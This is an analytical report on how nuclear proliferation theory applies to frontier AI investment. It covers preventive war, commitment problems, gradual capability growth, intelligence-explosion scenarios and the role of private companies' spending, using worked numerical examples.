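# Disanalogies between nuclear weapons programs and frontier AI investment

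## How states decide whether to prevent a rival's weapons program

Frontier AI investment is the money, computing power and research effort that go into AI models at or near the current limit of capability. To predict how rival governments will respond to it, analysts often draw on the study of nuclear proliferation, where political scientists have long examined when one state will use pressure or force to keep another from getting the bomb. The two cases differ in at least four ways. AI capability grows incrementally, companies do most of the investing, many developers work at once, and the models that might shift the balance of power are also commercial products. Each difference could make intervention more or less likely, depending on which part of the nuclear reasoning it changes, so this section explains that reasoning first.

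*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, its governance or the Cold War. These works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies are strategically important and have civilian and military uses. They often also argue that nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for a technology that could cause harm on a global scale. Competition between the United States and China also brings to mind the Soviet-American arms race, though most scholars in the review reject calling AI competition as a whole an "arms race" because AI has uses across the economy.

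An analogy can teach something even when it fails. The Baruch Plan, an early US proposal at the United Nations for international control of atomic materials, collapsed, and one of the reviewed works traces the Soviet rejection to a suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance. That is a warning for AI proposals whether or not AI resembles uranium. Hatz also argues that the vocabulary of nuclear theory is precise enough to show where the two cases differ, and that learning why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a finding. However, the review included only works that set out to derive insights from the nuclear domain, so it would miss researchers who found the analogy useless and dropped it.

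### Preventive war and the commitment problem

Preventive action is anything a state does to stop or slow a rival's expected gain in power, from export controls to bombing. The most extreme form is preventive war, which a state starts because it would rather fight now than face a stronger rival later. The preventer is the state considering such action, and the target is the state whose program it might stop.

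The motive for preventive war is old. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders' fear of growing Russian military power made them readier to risk a general war, but he thinks it acted in combination with other causes.

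Preventive war is hard to explain because fighting destroys things, so some division of whatever is in dispute should always leave both sides better off than a war would. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) describes how a commitment problem can keep states from agreeing on such a division. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, and a state may have good reason to break a promise later. If the other side can see this coming, it won't trust the promise now, even when both would gain from keeping it.

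Suppose a state begins building its first nuclear weapon, and a neighbour that disputes its claim to a border province finds out. The builder promises never to use the bomb to press that claim if the neighbour leaves the program alone. The builder may mean it, but it has no way to bind itself to the promise. Once it has the weapon, it can ask for more, and the neighbour, facing a stronger opponent, will have to give way.

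Fearon modeled this decision. In an illustrative case, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, and each values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, so the whole stream is worth 10. The preventer has even odds of winning a war today and would lose 1 from fighting whatever the outcome, so war is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to it. If the rival's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 70% next period and stay there, the rival can then demand 0.8 of the stake each period, because the preventer would rather accept 0.2 than fight at the new odds. Even if the rival gave up everything in the current period to avoid war, waiting would be worth only 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 to the preventer, so it attacks. If the rival's chance rose only to 55%, waiting could be worth 4.15, and the rival could prevent war with concessions.

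The size and speed of the shift in power matter. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power also underlie several other kinds of commitment problem. He describes a separate cause of war as well, in which a state fights because maintaining forces to deter an attack indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

In Fearon's account, a state considers preventive war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, not because it expects the rival to attack. It need not misjudge the rival or suspect it of bad intentions, because growing stronger itself gives a state an incentive to exploit its new strength. A rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive war by giving away part of its gain. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that won territory was expected to let others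 gain too, as an example of this.

The same difficulty appears in writing about AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if powerful AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. It concludes that the promise would be hard to make believable if adversaries were very confident that the advantage was coming and that Washington would use it, though great policy effort and technical breakthroughs might make it feasible. The prospects are better, it argues, where adversaries are still unsure, because restraint might then keep their worry below the level that triggers a preventive conflict. This fits Fearon's logic fairly well. Reassurance about motives doesn't help when a state already knows its rival's motives and fears its strength, so most of the hope of avoiding conflict has to come from doubt about whether the decisive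 advantage will arrive at all.

### When the rival chooses to arm

In Fearon's example, the rival becomes stronger as a country does when its economy outgrows its neighbour's. A weapons program instead changes relative power through a state's own decision to invest, which political scientists call an endogenous power shift. The distinction matters because a state that chooses to arm can also be talked or frightened out of it.

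*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a state's decision about whether to prevent a rival's weapons program. The rival, called the target, moves first and decides whether to invest in new military capability at a cost k. The capability does not arrive until the next period. In a reply to the article on the blog *Duck of Minerva*, David Lake calls this lag the model's key innovation because it gives the other state time to act.

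The preventer cannot directly observe whether the target has invested in weapons. If the target has invested, a signal reveals the program with some probability. If it has not, there is no signal, so the absence of a signal can mean either that the target has not invested or that its program went undetected. The preventer then either attacks or offers a division of the stakes, which the target can accept or refuse. If there is no war and the target did invest, it enters the next period armed and can bargain for a larger share.

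The formal conditions appear in the appendix, which Debs and Monteiro (2016) later corrected. Investment is not worth making when

δ[wT(1) − wT(0)] ≤ k.

Here wT(1) is what the target could expect from a war if armed, wT(0) is what it could expect if unarmed, and δ is the discount factor. The left side is the discounted gain from militarization. If that gain is no greater than k, the target has no reason to arm, even if nobody would stop it.

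The preventer also weighs the target's discounted gain from arming against the cost of a preventive war. When the shift in power is too small to justify a war, the preventer tolerates it, so the target arms and peace holds.

When the investment is worth making and the war is worth fighting, the outcome depends on detection. If detection is perfect, the target knows that the preventer will see any investment and attack before it matures, so the target would spend k and gain nothing. The threat of war therefore deters the target from investing, and the preventer, seeing no program, does not attack.

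Imperfect detection can still deter a rival from pursuing weapons. The rival will not start a program if its expected gain from going undetected is no greater than the program's cost, k. If the gain is 10 and the cost is 2, an 80% chance of detection is enough, because the expected gain is then 20% of 10, or 2.

Below that level, neither side can safely commit to one course of action. If the preventer never attacked without evidence of arming, the target would arm in secret. If the target always armed in secret, the preventer would attack even without evidence, and the target would then do better not to arm. In the only stable outcome, the target arms some of the time and the preventer sometimes attacks without having seen any evidence. This is how a hidden program, or just the possibility of one, leads to war without conclusive evidence.

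The table illustrates the pattern with 300 plays of the game, using a gain of 10, an investment cost of 2 and a 50% chance of detection. Only the cost of war differs between the two columns.

| Out of 300 plays | War costs 5 | War costs 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target arms | 200 | 120 |
| Preventer detects the program and attacks | 100 | 60 |
| Preventer sees nothing | 200 | 240 |
| Preventer sees nothing and attacks anyway | 120 | 144 |
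| Attacks on a target that was not arming | 60 | 108 |
| All wars | 220 | 204 |
| Share of wars against a target that was not arming | 27% | 53% |

After silence, a strike is worthwhile for the preventer if the chance that the target is secretly arming, multiplied by 10, is greater than the losses from war. The chance must therefore be more than 50% if the losses are 5, but only more than 25% if they are 2.5. With the lower losses, the target knows that the preventer will strike on weaker suspicion, so it arms less often and wars become slightly rarer. But the preventer still attacks after silence, and the silent target is now more likely not to be arming. In the right-hand column, over half the wars are against a state with no secret program.

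Making preventive wars more effective has the same effect as making them less costly. In the longer version of the model, a preventive war removes the target's option to arm for a number of periods, so the preventer can spread the war's cost over those periods. With a discount factor of 0.9, a war that prevents arming for one period has to justify about 53% of its cost per period, while a war that prevents it for ten has to justify only about 15%. As a result, a larger share of more effective preventive wars are mistakenly aimed at states that are not arming. However, according to the appendix, the overall chance of war falls as effectiveness rises where war is already possible, although greater effectiveness also makes war possible in a wider range of situations.

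The preventer can sometimes pay the target not to arm. But a payment large enough to satisfy the target also makes war more attractive to the preventer, since war would disarm the target without any payment. Debs and Monteiro show that such a deal can fail even between very patient states, which is surprising because patience usually helps cooperation in repeated games.

Their own example is the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to *Case Study: Iraq*, by the presidential commission that later examined the intelligence, most US agencies judged in October 2002 with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program and would probably have a weapon within the decade. After the invasion, investigators found no attempt to rebuild the program since 1991.

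Analysts overestimated Iraq's program partly because they had underestimated it before. In November 1990 they expected no Iraqi weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered a much more advanced program than anyone had assessed. From then on, a lack of evidence did little to reassure them. When Iraq said that some aluminium tubes were for rockets, they treated the explanation as a cover story.

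The case fits the model's claim that finding no evidence of a weapons program is weak reassurance when the program can escape detection. But the model leaves out any history of concealment, which did much to make analysts distrust the lack of evidence from Iraq. The model also rules out false alarms, but the tubes were one, and most agencies considered them "compelling evidence". The commission also blamed poor collection and careless analysis, which a model of two rational players leaves out. Iraq shows that a state may go to war over a weapons program that does not exist, but it is weaker evidence that the calculation in the model leads states to do so.

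### A simplified calculation

Applying the nuclear logic to AI calls for a simpler model than a game with mixed strategies, so this report reduces the game to the two conditions below. They leave out bargaining and discounting but keep the comparisons that determine the model's results. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter.

Let L be the preventer's loss if the target succeeds, s the share of that loss which prevention averts, and C the cost of prevention. The preventer acts when

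s × L > C.

In the baseline case, L is 10. A strike sets the program back six years and the preventer looks ten years ahead, so s is 0.6. C is 4 and covers all the costs of prevention, including the military operation, retaliation and lost trade. Prevention gains 0.6 × 10 = 6 at a cost of 4, so the preventer goes ahead.

That margin is small. If the strike delayed the program by less than four years, or if the cost C rose above 6, prevention would no longer be worthwhile. Doubt about whether the target is arming also narrows the margin. A preventer has to multiply the gain of 6 by its confidence that the program exists, so with C at 4 it needs to be at least 67% sure. If a strike could end the program for the whole decade, s would be 1 and the necessary confidence would drop to 40%. This is the simplified form of the result about effective wars and innocent targets.

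The same inequality applies to measures short of war. An export control might avert a fifth of the loss for a cost of 1, gaining 2. It does less than a strike, but a government that would never order one might still find it worth doing.

The three terms also help to sort arguments about AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have historically resorted to preventive war, but gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and so act on a much smaller L than the true one. Eliminating a rival's program might not be feasible, which lowers s. And it is hard to picture a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, because C would be enormous and the visible L small. Any one of these could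 be enough to stop a state from acting. They could also change at different speeds. A single alarming demonstration might raise the perceived L overnight without making a rival's data centres any easier to destroy.

The target has its own decision to make. Let v be the civilian return on its investment, g the gain in power, k the cost of investing and h the harm it suffers from a strike. It pays k whatever happens. If no strike comes, it collects v + g. If a strike comes, it loses both and suffers h as well. With p standing for the probability of a strike, investing is worth, on average,

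(1 − p)(v + g) − p × h − k.

This is positive, and the target invests, unless the chance of a strike exceeds

(v + g − k) / (v + g + h).

For the baseline weapons program, v is 0, g is 10, k is 2 and h is 12. The threshold is 8/22, so a strike probability of about 36% is enough to deter the target. Because a failed attempt would do it so much harm, the target gives up a project that would return five times its cost if it succeeded.

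If h is zero as well as v, the threshold becomes 8/10, or 80%, the same detection rate needed in the Debs and Monteiro game with the same gain and cost. In their game, a strike removes the new capability but leaves the target no worse off than if it had never invested, apart from the wasted k. Real strikes also kill people and wreck facilities, so a moderate chance of a strike can deter investment as effectively as near-certain detection does in the model.

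In the baseline, the preventer would strike any program it discovered, because C is 4, which is less than 6. The target's risk of a strike therefore equals its risk of discovery, and a risk above 36% keeps it from starting. If C rose to 7, discovery would no longer lead to a strike, and the target could build in the open. The threat must also depend on whether the target arms, because a state that expects an attack either way gains nothing by holding back.

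### What the nuclear model takes for granted

Four assumptions sit underneath this reasoning, and for a nuclear weapons program they are reasonable first approximations.

In the model, the target is either armed or unarmed, and the whole shift in power arrives at one moment, so the preventer knows what it is trying to stop and roughly how long it has. The investor is a government, so the actor that pays k is the same one that would gain g and suffer h, and a threat against the country reaches whoever makes the decision. There is one target with one program, so stopping that program stops the threat, at least for a time. The only payoff from the investment is a better position in a future war or negotiation, which is why v was zero.

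Actual nuclear programs fit none of these assumptions exactly. Nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having built one, already makes it hard to divide states into armed and unarmed. The record of strikes on nuclear facilities is a better guide to s than any invented number.

Frontier AI departs much further from these assumptions. Its capability accumulates from one model to the next, with no agreed equivalent of a first nuclear test, so it is unclear when the preventer would suffer L and what a strike would be meant to avoid. Companies make most of the investments and weigh their own revenue against their own costs, while much of g and h falls on the state around them. Several frontier developers work at the same time, sometimes in the same country, so disabling one may avert only a small part of the loss. Finally, v is large. A developer with paying customers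 has a reason to invest even if the military gain is zero, and the preventer may itself be buying the target's products.

Hatz found that the differences scholars cite most often include the role of private industry and AI's broad civilian use. Scholars also cite the difficulty of detecting software, the speed of progress and the lack of a consensus about the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Most of these differences affect the signal a state receives about its rival's program. An intelligence service can photograph a data centre from orbit and still not know what the models inside can do. In Debs and Monteiro's game, states attack on suspicion in this situation.

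## Gradual capability growth instead of a single threshold

In the simplest case, a state that wants to stop a rival's nuclear program has to act before the rival gets the bomb. Frontier AI has no obvious deadline like this. Each model is somewhat better than the one before it, so a government worried about a rival can nearly always wait for another release before deciding. This should make preventive action less likely, and the bargaining models support that up to a point. But their result depends on capabilities growing in small steps, and continuous growth can still be fast.

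### Why the size of each step matters

A state that is losing ground gives up only a little by waiting one more period, because it can still fight then, with odds worsened only by what its rival gained in between. The rising state therefore only has to offer enough each period to compensate for that period's shift in power, rather than for its whole rise at once.

Suppose the declining state will lose 10 in total from the other state's rise, and the rising state can concede at most 3 per period, in territory, trade or something else. If the loss comes all at once, a concession of 3 is far too small, and the declining state does better to attack beforehand. If it comes in ten steps of 1, the rising state can offset each step with a concession of 1, and the same shift in power happens without a war.

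If each step is instead twice the size of the last, the rising state can compensate the declining state for steps of 1 and 2, but not for the third step of 4, because it has only 3 to offer. Offering extra in advance wouldn't help, because the declining state could keep the concession and attack anyway. The bargain therefore fails at the third step, even though that step was predictable from the first two and would have brought the total rise to only 7, less than the 10 that ten small steps delivered peacefully.

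Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, restates a model from his 1999 book that makes the same point formally. The rising state's chance of winning a war goes up by Δ in each of several periods. The declining state is sure to fight if

δΔ > (1 − δ)p + d + δr.

Here p is the rising state's current chance of winning, d and r are the costs of war to the declining and rising states as shares of the stake, and δ is the discount factor. For patient states δ is close to 1, and the condition becomes roughly Δ > d + r. Both sides' costs count because the states can bargain over what each saves by avoiding war. If war would cost each side a tenth of the stake, a rise of more than 20 percentage points in one period leads to war. A rise of 5 points doesn't meet the condition.

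Powell suspected that ordinary differences in economic growth produce shifts too small to cause war in this way, though he thought it extremely hard to choose realistic numbers for such a simple model. A first nuclear weapon is much more likely to be a shift too big to bargain over. AI could produce either kind of shift, depending on how much military power each advance brings.

The same pattern appears when states bargain over land that is itself a source of military strength. If strength changes smoothly with territory, the stronger state can take land in slices, none of them worth fighting a war over. The danger of war comes when a small transfer, such as a mountain pass, produces a jump in strength. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fraction d of the stake, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d) to make fighting certain. That is 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of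 the stake, but only about 5 when it destroys a twentieth.

Fearon points out that two states will fight over such territory only if they can't adjust the balance of power in small amounts. AI seems to allow such adjustments. A leading state could offer a rival chips, computing time, or access to a model with particular abilities removed, and change the amount every few months. A bomb is much harder to share in portions. However, a state that hands over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can't take them back.

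In the models, a period is one round of bargaining. For actual governments, it is the time they need to notice a change, work out what it means and agree on a response. If a rival gains 1 every three months and the two sides can reach agreement in that time, each step is 1. If they need a year, the rival gains 4 before they agree, which is more than the 3 it can concede. Slower diplomacy therefore makes each step larger, even when the technology grows at the same rate.

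### Slow growth that still leads to war

Powell's condition is sufficient for war, but not necessary. Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they last long enough, and that the war may come only after a delay.

A version of Powell's example shows how this can happen. Two very patient states divide a stream of benefits worth 100 in total. They are evenly matched, and war would cost each 10, so fighting now is worth 40 to either. The rising state's chance of winning grows by 5 percentage points per period, far below the 20 that would make war certain. After five periods, though, it will have a 75% chance of winning, and fighting will then be worth 65 to it. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is worth about 62 today. The rising state can get this by waiting, so it won't accept less, which leaves only 38 for its rival. The rival can get 40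 by attacking now, so peace can't last through all five periods.

In the earlier example of ten small steps, the rising state could give up another 3 every period. Here its concessions are largely promises about the future, which further growth undermines. A rival would believe some promises if the rise stopped after one step, but not when four more steps are coming. A modest yearly gain in AI capability therefore does little to reassure a rival that expects the gains to continue for a decade.

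A gradual rise can also make a preventive strike less worthwhile each year, until it is no longer worth making. In the baseline, the loss L is 10, a strike averts 0.6 of it, and the strike's cost C is 4. Suppose that C rises by 1 each year, perhaps because the target disperses its data centres and prepares its retaliation, and that the loss still open to prevention falls by 1 because the target has already made some of its gains. Striking now is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Striking a year later is worth 5.4 − 5 = 0.4, and the year after that 4.8 − 6 = −1.2, so a preventer that is going to strike should do it immediately.

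But waiting may let the preventer learn whether the threat is real. Suppose it can't tell whether L is 10 or zero, but will find out in a year. If neither the cost nor the loss changes, it should always wait, because it can make the same strike next year knowing L. If the window closes at the rate above, waiting offers only a chance of gaining 0.4, and the preventer should strike now if it is more than about 71% sure that the threat is real. So gradual growth favours waiting only if a strike next year would be nearly as good as one today.

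### Nuclear programs also advance by degrees

Nuclear programs have no perfectly sharp threshold either, as uranium enrichment shows most clearly. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, reactor fuel usually 3 to 5%, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Most of the work comes early, when there is the most unwanted material to remove. A state that has enriched uranium to 4% has done roughly two thirds of the work needed for weapons-grade material, and at 20% it has done about nine tenths.

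This is why analysts talk about breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to lengthen its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Japan's plutonium stocks and advanced industry have given it considerable nuclear latency for decades, but it has not built a weapon. A latent state may get some bargaining power from the option to build a weapon, so part of L comes before the first bomb.

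The shift doesn't end with the first bomb either. One untested device in a known location is a poor deterrent. A state also needs ways to deliver its weapons and some confidence that they would survive an attack, which may take many years to achieve.

Nuclear programs can also leave a rival with limited time to strike. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which enough of its enrichment would be inside the mountain at Fordow to put the program beyond Israel's reach. That point would have come before Iran had a weapon. Yet Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites that year or for many years afterwards, so limited time evidently isn't enough on its own to prompt a strike.

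Nuclear programs have markers that outsiders broadly agree on. Inspectors can measure enrichment levels and weigh stockpiles, and seismic stations can detect a test. A state that wants to stop a program can draw a red line at one of these markers, and the target knows where it is. To draw a similar line for AI, governments would first have to agree on what to measure.

### Smooth indexes and sudden abilities

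AI progress looks smooth on the best general measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into a single scale. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the highest score has risen in a roughly straight line by 14 points a year, while models without this feature have improved by only 6 points a year.

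Progress is less regular from one release to the next. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024 and o1 scored about 143 that December, a rise of 6 points in three months. The highest score rose by only 2 points in the next three and a half months, and by another 2 in the sixteen days after that. The uncertainty ranges for neighbouring models' scores also often overlap. A foreign government could therefore know the yearly rate quite well and still be unable to tell whether the latest release was a meaningful step.

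Particular abilities can change much more sharply than the index, because modest improvements in each step of a long task compound. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps in a row and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attacks. At 90% per step it succeeds in 12%, and at 99% in 82%.

The shape of the trend also depends on the unit of measurement. The newsletter writer heeki, in *Moving faster than policy*, summarises internal Anthropic data in which the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete on its own doubles every four months. An index rising in a straight line and a task length that keeps doubling can describe the same progress. If military power follows the index, it grows by about the same amount each year and bargaining might work. If it follows task length, the increases keep doubling, and a fixed capacity for concessions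 runs out quickly. Neither measure was designed to track military power, which matters more than how smooth either curve is.

AI capabilities could also grow substantially while an agreement is being negotiated. World powers and Iran took 20 months to get from an interim nuclear agreement in November 2013 to the full one. At current rates, the capabilities index would rise by about 23 points over such a period, and the length of tasks that models can complete would grow 32-fold. Negotiators could easily end up with terms suited to models that are no longer in use.

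### Could automated research produce a sudden acceleration?

Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. Better models would do more of the research that leads to the next models, which would be better still at that research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how this could happen if AI improves its own software, designs better chips or helps to manufacture more of them.

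There is some evidence that the process has begun. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the Anthropic data that heeki summarises. But code is only one input to research. Claude was still weak at choosing which problems to work on, according to the same data, although the gap was narrowing. The capabilities index also hasn't started growing anywhere near eight times as fast.

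Capability growth accelerates if research productivity rises faster than the difficulty of further progress. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months, and every doubling makes research twice as productive. If each new doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes three quarters as long, so the second takes 9 months and the third just under 7. The first three doublings take about 28 months in total, and the next seven take about 18. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 15 months and the third about 19, so progress keeps slowing.

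Sceptics expect the growing difficulty of research to prevent an intelligence explosion. David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), argues that the assumptions about growth lack support, partly because good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Computing power could also limit progress, since even a million automated researchers would need computers to test their ideas. The sceptics cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* point out that even a brilliant weapon design would have to go through procurement, production and training before it changed the balance of power. Explosive progress in AI research could therefore still shift military power gradually, although this applies less to cyberattacks, which don't require manufacturing.

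A preventer can worry about this without being certain. If it puts a substantial probability on a later explosion, it will care less about what the rival's next ordinary model can do than about how close that model brings the explosion. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to this situation and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The conclusion follows fairly naturally if the expected jump is large and the preventer could stop it. It is much weaker if rivals would catch up within months or if a strike would achieve little.

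### Can outsiders see a step coming?

Bargaining over small steps requires both sides to see them. This is difficult with AI because familiar tests stop measuring progress as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, scores on MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge test, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, but only to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. An observer who relied on this test would have concluded that progress was nearly over, but legitimate scores can't go much above 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

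Computing power seems like a better thing to monitor, since data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, but developers can also improve their models with better algorithms and training data, which are much easier to hide. In 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a rule that President Trump has since revoked. A fixed threshold like this misses more as algorithms improve, because a smaller training run can then produce an equally capable model. Counting a rival's chips can still help a government estimate how fast the rival might progress over several years, but it may not reveal the rival's next advance.

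Contributors to a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), disagree about whether faster and more visible progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be safer. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, uses AGI to mean a system that can reason, learn and plan autonomously in many domains. She argues that the main danger is a long, uncertain period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend and may assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under deep uncertainty. She thinks that if AGI arrived sooner, and in a way that others could observe, it could help governments predict each other's reactions.

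Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed is itself a danger because it encourages developers to cut corners. He notes that outside testing of new models often lasts only days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He and Kreps also disagree about how long the murky period will last. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

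Kreps's case for speed depends heavily on transparency, but she acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. Transparency can prevent wars that start from misjudgement, but in Fearon's account of preventive war the two sides already agree about the shift in power. The deeper problem is that showing a rival clearly that a large, fast shift is coming could make an attack more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly argues that states would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if it were evident that a rival's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion.

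The 1930s are a difficult case for the view that clarity brings peace. Powell describes how Britain and France made growing concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. As Britain learned more, it became more confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede, and it went to war. Kreps is probably right that confusion is dangerous when the underlying shift is small enough to bargain over, but confusion may delay war when the shift is too big for that.

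### When gradual growth lowers the incentive to prevent

Whether a government launches a preventive strike depends largely on whether it considers only the next step in a rival's growth or the whole rise. Suppose a government expects to lose 1 unit a year for ten years because of a rival's AI program, and a strike would prevent 0.6 units of that loss each year but bring a one-time loss of 4 units. A government that thinks one year ahead compares 0.6 with 4 and doesn't strike, and it reaches the same answer every year. A government that adds up the decade compares 6 with 4 and strikes. Democracies with short electoral cycles may well behave like the first government, and so may any cabinet that waits for a specific provocation.

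Rivals can also respond to gradual growth in small steps. A government that can't justify a strike over one new model might still tighten an export control or interfere with a rival's supply of chips, and do it again the following year. Political scientists call such limited, repeated action hassling. Gradual growth may therefore reduce the chance of war while increasing the total amount of preventive action.

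The incentive to use force should be lowest when progress is steady, rivals can see it, and they can renegotiate at least as fast as it happens. It also helps if the target's facilities will be about as vulnerable next year as they are now, because a state considering an attack then loses little by waiting. Progress on the capabilities index is reasonably steady. The other conditions are doubtful, since algorithmic progress is hard to see from outside and no government has negotiated a major arms agreement as fast as new models are released.

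A state has more incentive to strike preventively when the steps in its rival's capability grow faster than the concessions that could offset them, or when the rival is about to move its program out of reach. Expecting an intelligence explosion also raises the incentive, because it gives the state a reason to act while the rival's models are still fairly ordinary. At that stage, however, the state would have very little evidence to persuade its own cabinet or its allies that a strike was justified.

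## Companies rather than governments as the investors

In the nuclear model, a threat can work because the government that receives it can also cancel the program. Companies pay for most frontier AI development, so a state that wants to stop it in another country has to get that country's government to restrain a company. That government must take the threat seriously, find a legal power to regulate or seize the company, and use that power well enough to stop the investment. A court might block the government, or the company might move the work abroad.

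The baseline numbers from the nuclear case give a rough idea of how much this matters. A government that funds its own program gives it up once the risk of a strike passes 36%, partly because giving it up saves the investment cost k. When a company is paying, the government saves nothing, so its threshold rises to g/(g + h), which is 10/22 or about 45%. Restraining the company also has a cost r, such as compensation and lost political support, and the order may fail. If the order holds with probability q, the government will issue it only when the risk of a strike is greater than

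(g + r/q) / (g + h).

If r is 3 and an order is certain to hold, the threshold is 59%. If the order has only an even chance of holding, the threshold is 73%. A 50% risk of a strike would therefore stop the state program but not the private one. Any civilian return the government cares about raises the threshold further.

The preventer's test for whether to strike, s × L > C, stays the same because it doesn't depend on who pays for the program. But its threats will fail more often, which will lead to more strikes if the preventer is willing to carry them out, and only to some loss of influence if it was bluffing.

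A preventer could also bypass the government and put pressure on the company itself. The company might lose more from being shut out of a large foreign market than it expects to gain from its next model. The pressure could also be much cruder. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, includes AI researchers and investors among the people an attacker might target or coerce.

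### How much the companies are spending

The American companies Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta account for much of the world's spending on AI data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects their guidance to investors on capital spending, which covers buildings, chips and other equipment. The table gives their plans for 2026 in billions of dollars.

| Company | Guidance in January 2026 | Guidance in October 2026 |
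|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion this year. That could bring the total to $828 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. By comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year.

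The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost $1.89 billion through 1945. The think tank Brookings puts that at $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, which is roughly $30 billion to $45 billion today, depending on the price index. The four companies plan to spend that much every two to three weeks in 2026. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a single one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates AI spending relative to nuclear weapons spending, because the Manhattan Project paid for only the first few bombs. The later arsenal, including bombers, missiles and submarines, cost the United States trillions of dollars.

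Some of the companies' spending has nothing to do with AI. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*, by the credit analysts Chalfin and Pugh (2025), forecast in November 2025 that about 75% of the five largest cloud companies' 2026 spending would go to AI infrastructure, and the rest to traditional cloud services and other business. At that share, the companies' latest guidance would imply about $550 billion for AI. But the analysts made their forecast when they expected the five companies to spend only $602 billion. The share also can't be checked against company accounts because, as Epoch AI points out, Microsoft and its competitors don't disclose how much of their growth in assets is due to AI.

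Much of the AI spending also goes to systems that are far from the frontier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power together had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google gives about half of its machine-learning capacity to its cloud business, and Meta needs many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. A foreign government that treated all of the roughly $700 billion as a bid for military power would greatly overestimate the size of that bid.

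The company that owns a data centre is often not the one training models in it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This could make the target government's job easier, since it could order the owners to stop renting out chips instead of seizing a developer. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the US government would have fairly few companies to regulate if it decided to.

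### Why private investment might reassure a rival

A company's decision to build a data centre is weak evidence of its government's intentions. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is seeking a decisive military advantage, and that a rival with this aim would certainly build the necessary facilities. If it discovers a secret enrichment plant, which a state without military ambitions would build only 5% of the time, its estimate should rise to 83%. If it instead sees a huge data centre, which companies would have built 90% of the time anyway, its estimate should rise only to 22%. In the baseline case, the foreign government had to be at least 67% sure before it would strike, so only the discovery of the enrichment plant would make it sure enough.

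However, a commercial motive reassures only a government that worries about its rival's aims rather than its rival's future strength. Computers that a company bought to serve office workers can also run a military model.

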